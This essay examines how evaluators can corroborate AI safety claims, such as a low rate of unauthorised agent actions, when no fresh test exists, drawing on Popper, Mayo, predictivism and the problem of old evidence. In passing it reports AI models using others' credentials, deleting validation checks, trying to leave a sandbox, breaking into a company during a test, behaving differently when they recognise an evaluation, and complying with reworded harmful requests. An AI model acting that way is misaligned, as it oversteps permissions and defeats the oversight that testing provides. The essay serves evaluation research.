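# Corroborating safety claims about AI systems when no new test is available

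## What a safety claim is, and how a test stops being new

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, in given conditions, will not show a particular harmful behaviour, or will show it less often than a stated rate. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and customers, regulators and outside evaluators have to decide how far to believe them. A running example will be the claim that "in ordinary agent work this model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 task in 1,000". In agent work, the model carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's files. An unauthorised action is one that the people in charge of the task have not permitted. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI found in its own audits that models had used other people's credentials to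 complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data.

The claims that developers publish are often harder to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) identified 56 safety claims, across three areas, in the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour, risks and test results.) An outsider could test only 29 of these claims by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings, or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat. Some claims are also too vague for a single result to contradict. For example, a model that complies once does not contradict the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts".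 The running claim, by contrast, specifies a behaviour, a setting and a rate, so a bad enough result would count against it.

### What a pass is worth

To test the running claim, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and counts the unauthorised actions. The model passes if the count is low enough to be consistent with the claim. Most evaluations work this way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes researchers putting questions or scenarios to a system and analysing the responses. In a held-out test, the evaluator has kept the items away from the model and the people who tune it.

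How much the pass is worth depends on what a worse model would have done with the same tasks. Suppose every task was easy and nothing ever stood in the way. A model that helps itself to credentials whenever it gets stuck would never have got stuck, and it would have passed too. Now suppose that in most of the tasks a password is missing or a command fails for lack of permission. The reckless model would very probably have given itself away, so a pass on these tasks is worth much more. (The price is that a set full of obstacles no longer resembles ordinary work, and nobody can read its count directly as the rate in the claim.)

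The severity of a test is the probability that it would have exposed the claim as false if the claim were false. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, builds an account of evidence on this idea. In her account, data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and a fit that good would be improbable if the hypothesis were false.

A model can score high on a test of low severity. Both models that Moshood and colleagues examined refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in a published benchmark, but the results changed for some requests when the researchers reworded them. People who checked the answers confirmed 19 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the reworded one. These cases contradicted 6 of the 9 documented claims for which refusal was the right measure. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to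 list slurs against one ethnic group, then listed slurs against another when the request was worded more clumsily, and did so again in four repeat runs. Apparent failures also need checking, because automated graders had flagged 312 cases and people confirmed only 19.

Passing a severe test corroborates a claim but does not prove it. "Corroborates" is Karl Popper's term, and it means that the claim has survived a test it could have failed. Popper (1959), in *Popper's Deductivism*, calls a theory corroborated so long as it withstands detailed and severe tests and no other theory supersedes it, and he adds that later results may always overthrow it. He also thought it was a mistake to ask how probable a theory is instead of what trials it has withstood.

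Only part of Popper's account applies to AI evaluation. His favourite examples were universal statements, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single unauthorised action does not refute a claim that such actions occur in 1 task in 1,000. Only a count well out of line with that rate does, so failure is a matter of degree, just as success is. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of the remaining risk, which a list of passed tests does not supply.

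Claims that a system is unable to do something are the hardest to prove. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The running claim is easier to support because it concerns what the model does in ordinary work, which an evaluator can sample. Barnett and Thiergart would probably consider that support weaker than this suggests, because they hold that a model's good behaviour when evaluators stage a temptation is never robust evidence of its aims, since a sophisticated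 model might recognise the staging.

### Three senses in which a result can be new

Evaluators tend to put the most trust in a test that nobody could have prepared for. Philosophers of science have long argued about why a new result should count for more, and they do not all mean the same thing by "new". Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, sets out three accounts:

- Temporal novelty, which he credits to Imre Lakatos: nobody knew the result when the theorist proposed the theory.
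- Theoretical novelty, from Alan Musgrave: no rival theory accounts for the result.
- Use-novelty, from Elie Zahar: the theorist did not build the theory to fit the result.

A test result for an AI system is use-novel only if nobody used it to state the safety claim or to build the system.

A result can be novel in one of these senses but not the others. In an invented example, a customer checks 5,000 tasks that the model has done for it, finds two unauthorised actions and posts the count on its website in January. In March the developer, which has never seen the post, makes the running claim based on its own tests. The customer's count agrees with the claim. It isn't temporally novel, because it had been public for two months. It isn't theoretically novel either if the previous model had about the same record, because a sceptic who thought the model had not improved would have expected the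 same count. But it is use-novel, because the developer didn't use it to form the claim or train the model, and the customer could have found twenty unauthorised actions instead of two.

The standard example from physics is the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about before Einstein's general theory of relativity. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Zahar held that Einstein did not use it in constructing the theory, and Musgrave counted it as novel because it did not follow straightforwardly from Newtonian mechanics.

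Critics of use-novelty object that it makes a theory's standing depend on what the theorist was thinking. This objection is weaker for AI systems, because the training data and the log of scores the team saw before settling on a version are records of what was used. But AI testing has a problem that physics mostly lacks, which is that test items can shape a model before anyone has run the test on it. A score can therefore be new to everyone and still not be use-novel, whereas an astronomical result that nobody knows cannot have shaped a theory.

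### Four ways a test loses its novelty

The most obvious way for a test to stop being new is for its items to get into the training data, which evaluators call contamination. For example, the hardest task in a test of the running claim might have the model come across an administrator's password in a stray file. If somebody has described the task on a public forum, along with the right response of leaving the password alone and asking, a model trained on that thread may behave perfectly. Its pass would not be evidence that it would leave a password alone in a situation nobody has written about. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, raised a similar suspicion in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, saying that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. His conjecture was about tests of hacking skill, and the models may instead have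 become good at the tasks.

Developers can also use up a test even if no items leak. A team that trains twenty versions of a model, runs the same test on each and releases the best scorer has chosen that version partly for its luck on those items. Reading the failures, adjusting the training and testing again has a similar but slower effect. This is called adaptive reuse. A pass after adaptive reuse doesn't show that the failure rate is low outside the test, because the team would have continued until some version passed. Mayo describes a similar problem in statistics, where an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result excludes zero will very probably get that result even if the true value is zero.

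Tuning of this sort is often good engineering. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI on an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited, monitored use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. But a pass on the new evaluations mainly shows that the repair worked on the failures that prompted it, and those evaluations may not capture the next unexpected behaviour.

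Recognition can ruin a test that is new in all of the philosophers' senses. If a model can tell that it is being tested, a pass doesn't show how it behaves when it believes the work is real. Anthropic has conceded that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as tentative, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Recognition can also make a failure hard to interpret, because a model may behave worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI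 models in a safety test and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the test. What a model thought the test was measuring seemed to matter more than whether it had noticed a test at all.

Lastly, a test is not new if the developer already knew the result when it made the claim. Suppose the developer counts last quarter's logs, finds 0.7 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks and then announces "fewer than 1 in 1,000". The logs agree with the claim because the developer chose the claim to fit them. It may have set the threshold just above the observed rate, and it may also have decided which tasks were "ordinary" and which actions were "unauthorised" after seeing that rate. This kind of agreement is called accommodation, and by itself it does not show that the claim was ever at risk of being shown false.

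This loss is the least serious of the four. Measuring a rate and then reporting it is a sound way to learn it, provided the method would have given a different figure if the true rate were different. Mayo gives the example of finding a dent in her car, searching nearby for a car whose tail fin matched it, and finding one. Police had the driver back into the dent, and the fit was perfect. There were also silver paint chips on the fin. Mayo had used the dent both to pick out the suspect and as evidence against him, but the conclusion was still well tested because the wrong car was unlikely to fit so well. She concludes that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test.

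### Why fresh tests are scarce

In 2026, evaluators mostly cannot write a new test whenever an old one is no longer new, partly because they lack time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single access point with other testers and reach its usage limits before they can run anything large. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed these constraints to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

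Outside evaluators get access late, and only for a short time. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst failures could occur in that period. Access has since begun to widen. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

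Long tasks are also expensive. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on evaluations, mentions a study of AI research skill in which the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on 7 tasks. A safety test doesn't need a comparison group, but someone still has to write each task, pay for the computing and check the record of what the model did. Testing a claim about what happens in 1 task in 1,000 requires thousands of tasks.

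The tests that evaluators do manage to build quickly become less useful. Frontier models now score so high on routine security tests that the scores no longer separate them, and Axios reports that Cisco wrote its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. The next generation of models may also see through a setting that looked real to the last one, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns.

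Some harms are too rare or too dangerous to provoke in a test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) audited eight sets of tests and judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Buying better test material can also be dangerous. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder security test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be risky because models can attack real systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July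 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

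## Why successful predictions are thought to count for more

When no new test is available, an evaluator has to rely on results that were already known. Many philosophers hold that such results count for less than successful predictions. Barnes illustrates the intuition with two financial advisers who each have a detailed explanation of why a set of investments rose and fell over the past five years. One gave his explanation before the five years began, and the other gave hers afterwards. Most people would rather hire the first, although both explanations fit the same prices.

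Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. Older writers on the subject understood prediction in terms of temporal novelty, while most recent ones understand it in terms of use-novelty.

### The case for prediction, and two denials

The argument over whether successful predictions count for more began as a dispute about unobservable things. In the eighteenth century David Hartley explained sleep, paralysis, memory and much else by vibrations of a subtle fluid in the nerves. His critics replied that anyone could adjust such a hypothesis until it fitted the known facts. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered an essay on the wave theory of light in a competition. One of the judges, Poisson, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another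 physicist, Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel could not have adjusted his theory to fit it, because nobody had thought it was there.

William Whewell went too far when he concluded from successes of this sort that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several false theories that critics credit with impressive new predictions, including Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the sun going round the earth.

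Karl Popper claimed less for prediction than Whewell did, since he denied that any result makes a theory probable. He valued predictions that ran a real risk of being wrong. He thought that followers of Marx and Freud could explain whatever happened, whereas relativity made specific forecasts that could have failed. In his view, a confirmation should count only if people without the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. The running claim, that the new version of a model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 task in 1,000, is a risky forecast if the previous version did so in 1 in 50. If the previous version hardly ever did so, there is little risk that the forecast will fail, and its success adds little.

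Imre Lakatos applied the same standard to revisions. Scientists rarely drop a theory at the first bad result. They keep its core and change the assumptions around it. Lakatos required each change to predict some new fact, and at least some of these predictions had to turn out true. Suppose a model has used a colleague's password, and the developer amends its safety claim to add "except where a password is in plain view". The amended claim fits everything seen so far but gives no new prediction. If the developer says instead that the model treats any credential in its working folder as permitted, this implies that the model will also use access keys left there, which somebody can check.

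John Stuart Mill denied that successful predictions count for more. He wrote that they were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers attached weight to them. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and tried to explain why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, and the reason and the data then support it together. A hypothesis made up to fit the data often has only the data behind it. According to Keynes, a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen. On his account, a developer who forecasts a low rate because every tool has a permission check has two grounds for the claim, the check and the later count, and both would be just as good if the count had come first.

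Philosophers now distinguish two theses that this older debate did not separate. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, so a theory has more support simply because its author did not use the result in devising it. Weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a good method or a theory that wasn't adjusted to fit the data. Keynes's argument is against the strong thesis. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that no current theory of justification gives weight to where a hypothesis came from.

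Some philosophers have gone further than the strong thesis and held that data give no support at all to a hypothesis built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such data never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, finds that 300 are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though they produced it and a different draw would have produced a different one. A developer's count from its own logs supports a claim in the same way, provided that the logged tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the claim is about.

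Dellsén points out another odd consequence of the no-support view. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a hundred results, and its author then modifies it to fit one more while keeping the fit with the rest. Because the author built the new version to fit all 101 results, it would have no support on this view, while the less accurate original would still have plenty.

### A forecaster and a reciter

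The best-known argument for the weak thesis comes from *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988). One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reads back the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and has also put heads for the last. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But the people Maher asked gave the first person about a one-half chance of being right about the last toss, and the second a chance close to one.

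A smaller version, with ten tosses, shows where the difference comes from. Assume that a forecaster either has a method that is always right or is guessing, and that before any toss the chance of a reliable method is 1%. A reliable forecaster is certain to call ten tosses correctly. A guesser manages it with probability (1/2)^10, which is 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a forecaster with ten correct calls is reliable is

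0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91.

Among 10,000 such forecasters, about 100 would be reliable, and all of these would get ten out of ten. About 10 of the 9,900 guessers would too. So about 91% of the 110 or so forecasters with perfect records would be reliable. A reliable forecaster always gets the eleventh call right, and a guesser gets it right half the time, so the probability that a forecaster with a perfect record gets it right is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.96.

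The reciter also starts with a 1% chance of having a reliable method. Anyone can read back ten known results without a mistake, with or without such a method, so the ten matches leave that chance at 1%. The reciter's next call is therefore right with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.505.

The coin's record is the same in both cases. The advance calls add information about the person making them, which is why the argument supports only the weak thesis. Maher shows that the advantage of prediction disappears if we already know how good the person's method is. If we are sure that it is reliable, or sure that it is guesswork, we are equally confident of the next toss whether the person predicted the earlier results or recited them.

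The size of the effect also depends on the starting probability that a predictor is reliable and on how often a guesser would be right, and both figures are easy to get wrong. If reliable coin-callers are one in a million, ten correct calls raise the chance that a caller is reliable to only about 0.1%, and the eleventh call is hardly more likely to be right than a guess. The second figure is a numerical counterpart to Popper's demand that predictions be risky. Suppose a developer forecasts "low rate of unauthorised actions" for ten successive models, when nine models in ten have a low rate anyway. A guesser who always said "low" would get all ten right about 35% of the time, so the developer's perfect record raises the chance that its method is reliable from 1% to only about 3%.

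Maher also lists conditions under which the argument fails, such as when the choice between forecasting and reciting itself carries information about the outcome. A developer could bring this about by testing privately and announcing a "forecast" only after seeing a good result. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who does something similar. She gathers evidence in secret, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up. They observe that her lie seems to matter to the strength of her evidence, which would be strange if prediction were worth no more than accommodation.

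Maher's historical example is Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev had 62 elements in his table and described three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical until the discovery of gallium and then scandium, which matched two of his descriptions. They then expected the third element, germanium, to be discovered too. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 added far too little data to explain this change of mind, so the chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the new elements. Historians disagree about this. Douglas and Magnus think it is still unclear how far the predictions persuaded chemists and how far the table's neat arrangement of known facts did. Even if the predictions did persuade chemists, that would not show that the chemists were right to be persuaded.

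### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton's argument starts from the dangers of accommodation, which means making a theory fit data that are already known. Someone doing this is under pressure to stretch the theory, which may then fit the data but fit badly with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When chemists found that some things gain weight when they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. People who make a forecast don't yet know the result, so they can't stretch the theory to fit it.

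Fudging a safety claim can look reasonable. Suppose a developer wants to claim fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks, and finds 14 in the logs of 10,000 tasks. Staff set aside 9 of the 14, some because the customer had written confusing instructions and others because the permission settings were arguably wrong. That leaves 5, or about 0.5 per 1,000, which is below the claimed limit. Each exclusion may be defensible, but staff would not have looked for exclusions if the first count had been 5, and they did not search the other 9,986 tasks for unauthorised actions that the first count had missed.

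Lipton argues that the order matters because people judge their own adjustments badly. A scientist may honestly think an adjustment is natural when colleagues can see that it is forced. A reader can look at the nine exclusions and judge them without caring about what came first, but an outsider who cannot check every adjustment has a reason to discount accommodated results in general.

Dellsén argues, however, that someone who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to bend the data towards it, which someone with no hypothesis yet lacks. People can do this without meaning to. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he thought made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists then reported seeing the effect, although the radiation did not exist. Graders who know what rate their company has promised could misread borderline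 transcripts in the same way. This advantage of accommodation is probably smaller for safety claims than in Dellsén's cases, because a developer hopes for a low count whether or not it has announced one.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a more technical danger, overfitting. Real data contain noise, meaning chance variation that will not repeat. A theory flexible enough to match every data point also matches the noise, so it does worse on new data. A correct prediction is evidence that a theory is not overfitted, because matching the noise in the old data does not help it predict the new data.

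Statisticians can also guard against overfitting without waiting for new data. The Akaike score estimates how well a model (here, a family of statistical hypotheses) will predict, using only the data in hand:

score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data, and a value closer to zero means a closer fit. The subtraction penalizes flexibility because, as *Model Selection* explains, the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses the model includes.

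Suppose ten customers have each run 1,000 tasks, with 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 0, 1 and 1 unauthorised actions. A simple account gives every customer the same rate, estimated from the data as 1 in 1,000. A flexible account gives each customer a separate rate.

| Account | Log-likelihood of best fit | Adjustable parameters | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all customers | −12.5 | 1 | −13.5 |
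| A separate rate for each customer | −7.8 | 10 | −17.8 |

The flexible account fits better, as it always must, but the simple one has the higher score and should do better on next quarter's tasks. It isn't hard to see why. The flexible account puts the risk at exactly zero for the three customers who have had no incident, and a single incident at any of them would refute it. (With counts this small the score is only a rough guide.)

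Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If we can compute the Akaike scores of both theories, we should compare the scores, and Penny's successful prediction gives her theory no extra support. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that hers has the higher score. On this view, accommodation is a fault only when the method of fitting does nothing to prevent overfitting.

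However, an evaluator cannot compute an Akaike score for a language model by counting its internal parameters. *What is overfitting* (2021) quotes the researcher Mikhail Belkin on the finding, contrary to statisticians' intuitions, that a system can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. A very large number of parameters is therefore poor evidence that a system has overfitted. The score is more useful for simple statistical claims about a system, such as claims about its failure rates. Results on data that the system has not been fitted to are still a better guide to the system itself.

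### What Howson and Lange explain without the date

Howson, following Keynes, showed how a theory can seem to earn credit for a successful prediction when its advantage over a rival was there from the start. Suppose there are two explanations of a model's unauthorised actions. The first is that the terminal's broad permissions caused them, which implies that every incident will involve the terminal. The second is that the cause was a misleading line in the instructions for one of the model's ten tools, with the tool left unspecified. Before anyone opens the logs, an evaluator gives each explanation a probability of 20%. The logs show that every incident involved the terminal. Supporters of the second explanation now say that the misleading line must be in the terminal's instructions.

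Both explanations now fit the pattern perfectly, but only the permissions explanation predicted it, while its rival accommodated it. The permissions explanation is also ten times as probable, which a predictivist might attribute to its successful prediction. Howson would attribute it to the starting probabilities. The 20% for a misleading line was spread over ten tools, so the version that names the terminal started with only 2%. The ratio was already ten to one before the logs, and they didn't change it. It would be the same if somebody had thought of the permissions explanation only after reading the logs, so long as the other grounds for it were equally good.

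Marc Lange replaced the irregular sequence in Maher's example with 99 tosses that alternate strictly between tails and heads. Again, one person predicts the tosses in advance, another only watches, and both then say that the pattern will continue. In this case there is little or no difference in how far we trust them. Ten tosses are enough to show the effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something makes the coin alternate, and that it is equally likely to start on either side. After ten alternating tosses, someone who has only watched should raise that chance to about 84% and expect the next toss to continue the pattern with probability 0.92, compared with only 0.505 for someone who has only watched an irregular sequence.

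Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list of results is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected statements, so the truth of some is no reason to believe the rest. The forecaster's success suggests a hidden connection between the tosses. In the alternating sequence, everybody can already see a connection, so the forecaster's success adds little. Lange thinks that fitting a theory to known facts tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions. A safety claim can also be an arbitrary conjunction. "The model stays within its permissions in coding, in scheduling and in customer accounts" may just join three separate test results, which would be little evidence about a fourth kind of work. If every tool call passes through the same permission check, success in three kinds of work is better evidence about the fourth.

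None of this refutes Maher's calculation. Howson and Lange describe cases in which the evaluator can see what matters, either a prior reason or a pattern in the data. In Maher's case nobody can see the forecaster's method, and ten correct predictions are the only evidence that there is one. Keynes could agree, since the predictions are how an outsider learns that the forecaster had a good reason. This leaves little support for the strong thesis, but the weak thesis still holds for people with incomplete information.

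The practical value of the weak thesis is less certain. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds that prediction has at best modest advantages, in limited circumstances, and argues that more accommodated data can often outweigh them. He also warns that success is an unreliable sign of truth when many people compete over a long time to make successful predictions. This could happen by chance. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses at random, one on average will get all ten right, and everyone will hear about that person.

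### When an evaluator can ignore the date

If successful predictions matter because they indicate how a claim was made, an evaluator who can check that directly has less need of them. For a safety claim, this means finding out when the developer fixed the rate and the definitions of "ordinary" and "unauthorised", what it changed after seeing results, how many versions of the model it scored on the test, and what went into the training data. If the records show that the developer trained one version, fixed its definitions beforehand and never used the test results, those results deserve the same weight whether they came before or after the claim.

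Most outsiders cannot inspect such records, so the date still gives them information. A forecast registered in advance is useful mainly to them, because it rules out some kinds of fudging they could not otherwise detect. When an evaluator cannot tell whether a developer used a result, Douglas and Magnus sensibly suggest treating it as accommodated and giving it the credit that accommodated evidence deserves. Howson's urn shows that such evidence does deserve some credit.

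The date would matter even with full access. Roger White, another defender of predictivism, argues that scientists are never completely sure how reliable their own methods and instruments are, so even well-informed people learn something from a successful prediction. A developer's own staff are in that situation, because they can read every log and still not notice that they set aside nine incidents because they wanted a lower number.

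## When explaining a known anomaly supports a claim

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun advances slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets causes most of this movement, but nineteenth-century astronomers found an excess of about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) that Newtonian theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein calculated from his general theory of relativity that the excess should be 43 arcseconds, well within the error of the measurements, which gave 45 plus or minus 5. According to *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017), practically all physicists then and since have regarded this as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests, ahead of even the bending of starlight by the sun, which nobody had observed before Einstein predicted it.

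An anomaly is an observed result that the accepted account gave no reason to expect. If explaining one can support a theory as strongly as a successful prediction, evaluators of AI systems can get more evidence from results they already have. But people also explain anomalies away, and their excuses can be hard to tell from real explanations.

### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians seem unable to count Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity at all. For a Bayesian, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

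P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

By 1915 astronomers were certain of the excess, so for them P(E) was 1. P(E given H) was also 1, because someone who is certain of E remains certain of it when supposing that H is true. P(H given E) therefore equaled P(H), so the excess did not make relativity more probable. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, concludes that support from a well-known anomaly seems impossible to describe in these terms.

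Colin Howson replied in the 1980s that we should work out how far E would raise the probability of H for someone who knew everything else but had not yet learned E. Suppose a model usually takes several unauthorised actions a week, but took none during one week last spring, and nobody knew why. An evaluator now suspects that a faulty search tool provokes most of these actions, and the logs show that the tool was off in the quiet week. To apply Howson's reply, she pretends not to know that it was off. She does know that the tool is off in three weeks out of ten. If it has nothing to do with the unauthorised actions, there is a 0.3 chance that it was off in the quiet week. If it is the cause, she puts the chance at 0.9. Her other knowledge of the tool leads her to give the hypothesis a starting probability of 0.2. The new probability is

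(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The old log entry has more than doubled the probability that the tool is to blame, although something else is still slightly more likely.

This calculation is easy because the evaluator can set one log entry aside without disturbing anything else she knows. Sprenger describes several ways this can fail. Other beliefs may depend on the old result. People may have become sure of it gradually, so there is no earlier moment at which to consult their opinions. Or nobody would have thought of the hypothesis without it. If the evaluator came to suspect the search tool only because of the quiet week, her 0.2 is a guess about what she would have believed if the question had never come up. In such cases, everyone may agree that the old result supports the hypothesis without being able to say by how much.

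Howson later gave up this form of the reply. He argues that if probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, someone who knows E can't consistently give it a probability below 1. In his 2017 paper he treats a probability as the plausibility of one statement given certain others, regardless of who believes them. We can then leave Mercury's orbit out of the statements we start from. The observed excess is practically certain under relativity and extremely improbable under classical theory. If the ratio between the two probabilities were 10,000 to 1, a theory that started with a probability of 1% would end at about 99%.

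Daniel Garber had proposed another solution. Einstein already knew about the excess in 1915, but then learned that his theory implied it. According to Garber, this discovery was what supported the theory. Howson agrees that the discovery made people more confident, but he thinks the orbit itself was the evidence. He remarks that a drug might also make someone more confident in relativity without being evidence for it.

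A close fit to the data is not enough on either of Howson's views. He imagines someone who tosses a coin 100 times and then proposes that the coin gave exactly that result and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. Nobody would think the tosses supported this hypothesis, even though it fits them perfectly and the hypothesis of a fair coin does not. Howson's explanation is that its starting probability was zero or nearly zero.

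### Support for a version and support for the core

Other philosophers would add that the result was written into the green-cheese hypothesis. Elie Zahar and John Worrall generalized this objection into the requirement of use-novelty. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* quotes Worrall as saying that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it.

Under Zahar's first version of the rule, from 1973, a fact could not support a theory if it belonged to the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Alan Musgrave objected that two scientists could then arrive at the same theory by different routes and have different amounts of evidence for it. Carrier adds that historians often cannot establish the route. They have variously traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to the weight that metals gain when heated, the release of gas in some reactions, the nature of acids and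 the disappearance of diamonds at high temperatures. Under Zahar's rule, each of these histories would give the theory a different set of supporting facts.

Worrall's version depends less on biography, because it concerns what a theorist needed the data for. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, imagines a physicist who already accepts that light consists of waves but does not know the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. She shines the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, and measures the distance X from the central bright band to the next. The wave theory implies that

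wavelength = d × X / √(X² + D²).

If the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 m away and X is 1.18 mm, the wavelength is about 0.00059 mm. For anyone who accepts the wave theory, the measurement of X is excellent evidence for this figure, even though the physicist used it to calculate the figure. But it is no evidence for the wave theory itself, because a distance of 1 mm or 2 mm would simply have given her a different wavelength.

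This kind of support is conditional because it depends on a general theory that people already accept. Worrall points out that fossils give conditional support to one version of creationism, in which God made the world in 4004 BC with bone-shaped objects already in the rocks. The fossils give someone who already believes in creation a very good reason to choose this version, but no reason to believe in creation in the first place, because creationists could have accommodated any other pattern in the rocks just as easily.

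Mercury's orbit gives relativity unconditional support, because the 43 arcseconds follow from the core of the theory. Einstein had no adjustable quantity he could set to get that answer, and if his theory had implied 20 arcseconds or 80, the result would have counted against it. Worrall thinks a theory has survived a test if it could have been wrong about a known result and was right. He also thinks a result can support two rival theories at once. For example, Newton's theory and Einstein's both account for the precession of the equinoxes, the effect of a slow wobble in the earth's axis. Worrall says this supports both theories but doesn't help us choose between them.

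Conditional support is only as good as the theory it depends on. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used oddities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be if Newton's theory was right. Astronomers found Neptune there, and Worrall counts this among the most impressive confirmations in the history of science. Le Verrier later explained Mercury's excess by proposing a small planet close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but there is no such planet. The reasoning was much the same in both cases, and only an independent observation could show which explanation was right.

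A failure rate that a developer calculates from its own logs is like the wavelength in Worrall's example. The failure count supports the calculated rate only if the model fails at a steady rate, and it isn't evidence that the model does, because any count would have yielded a rate. The developer could get evidence of whether the rate is steady by comparing the counts for different months or customers.

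### When reusing data does no harm

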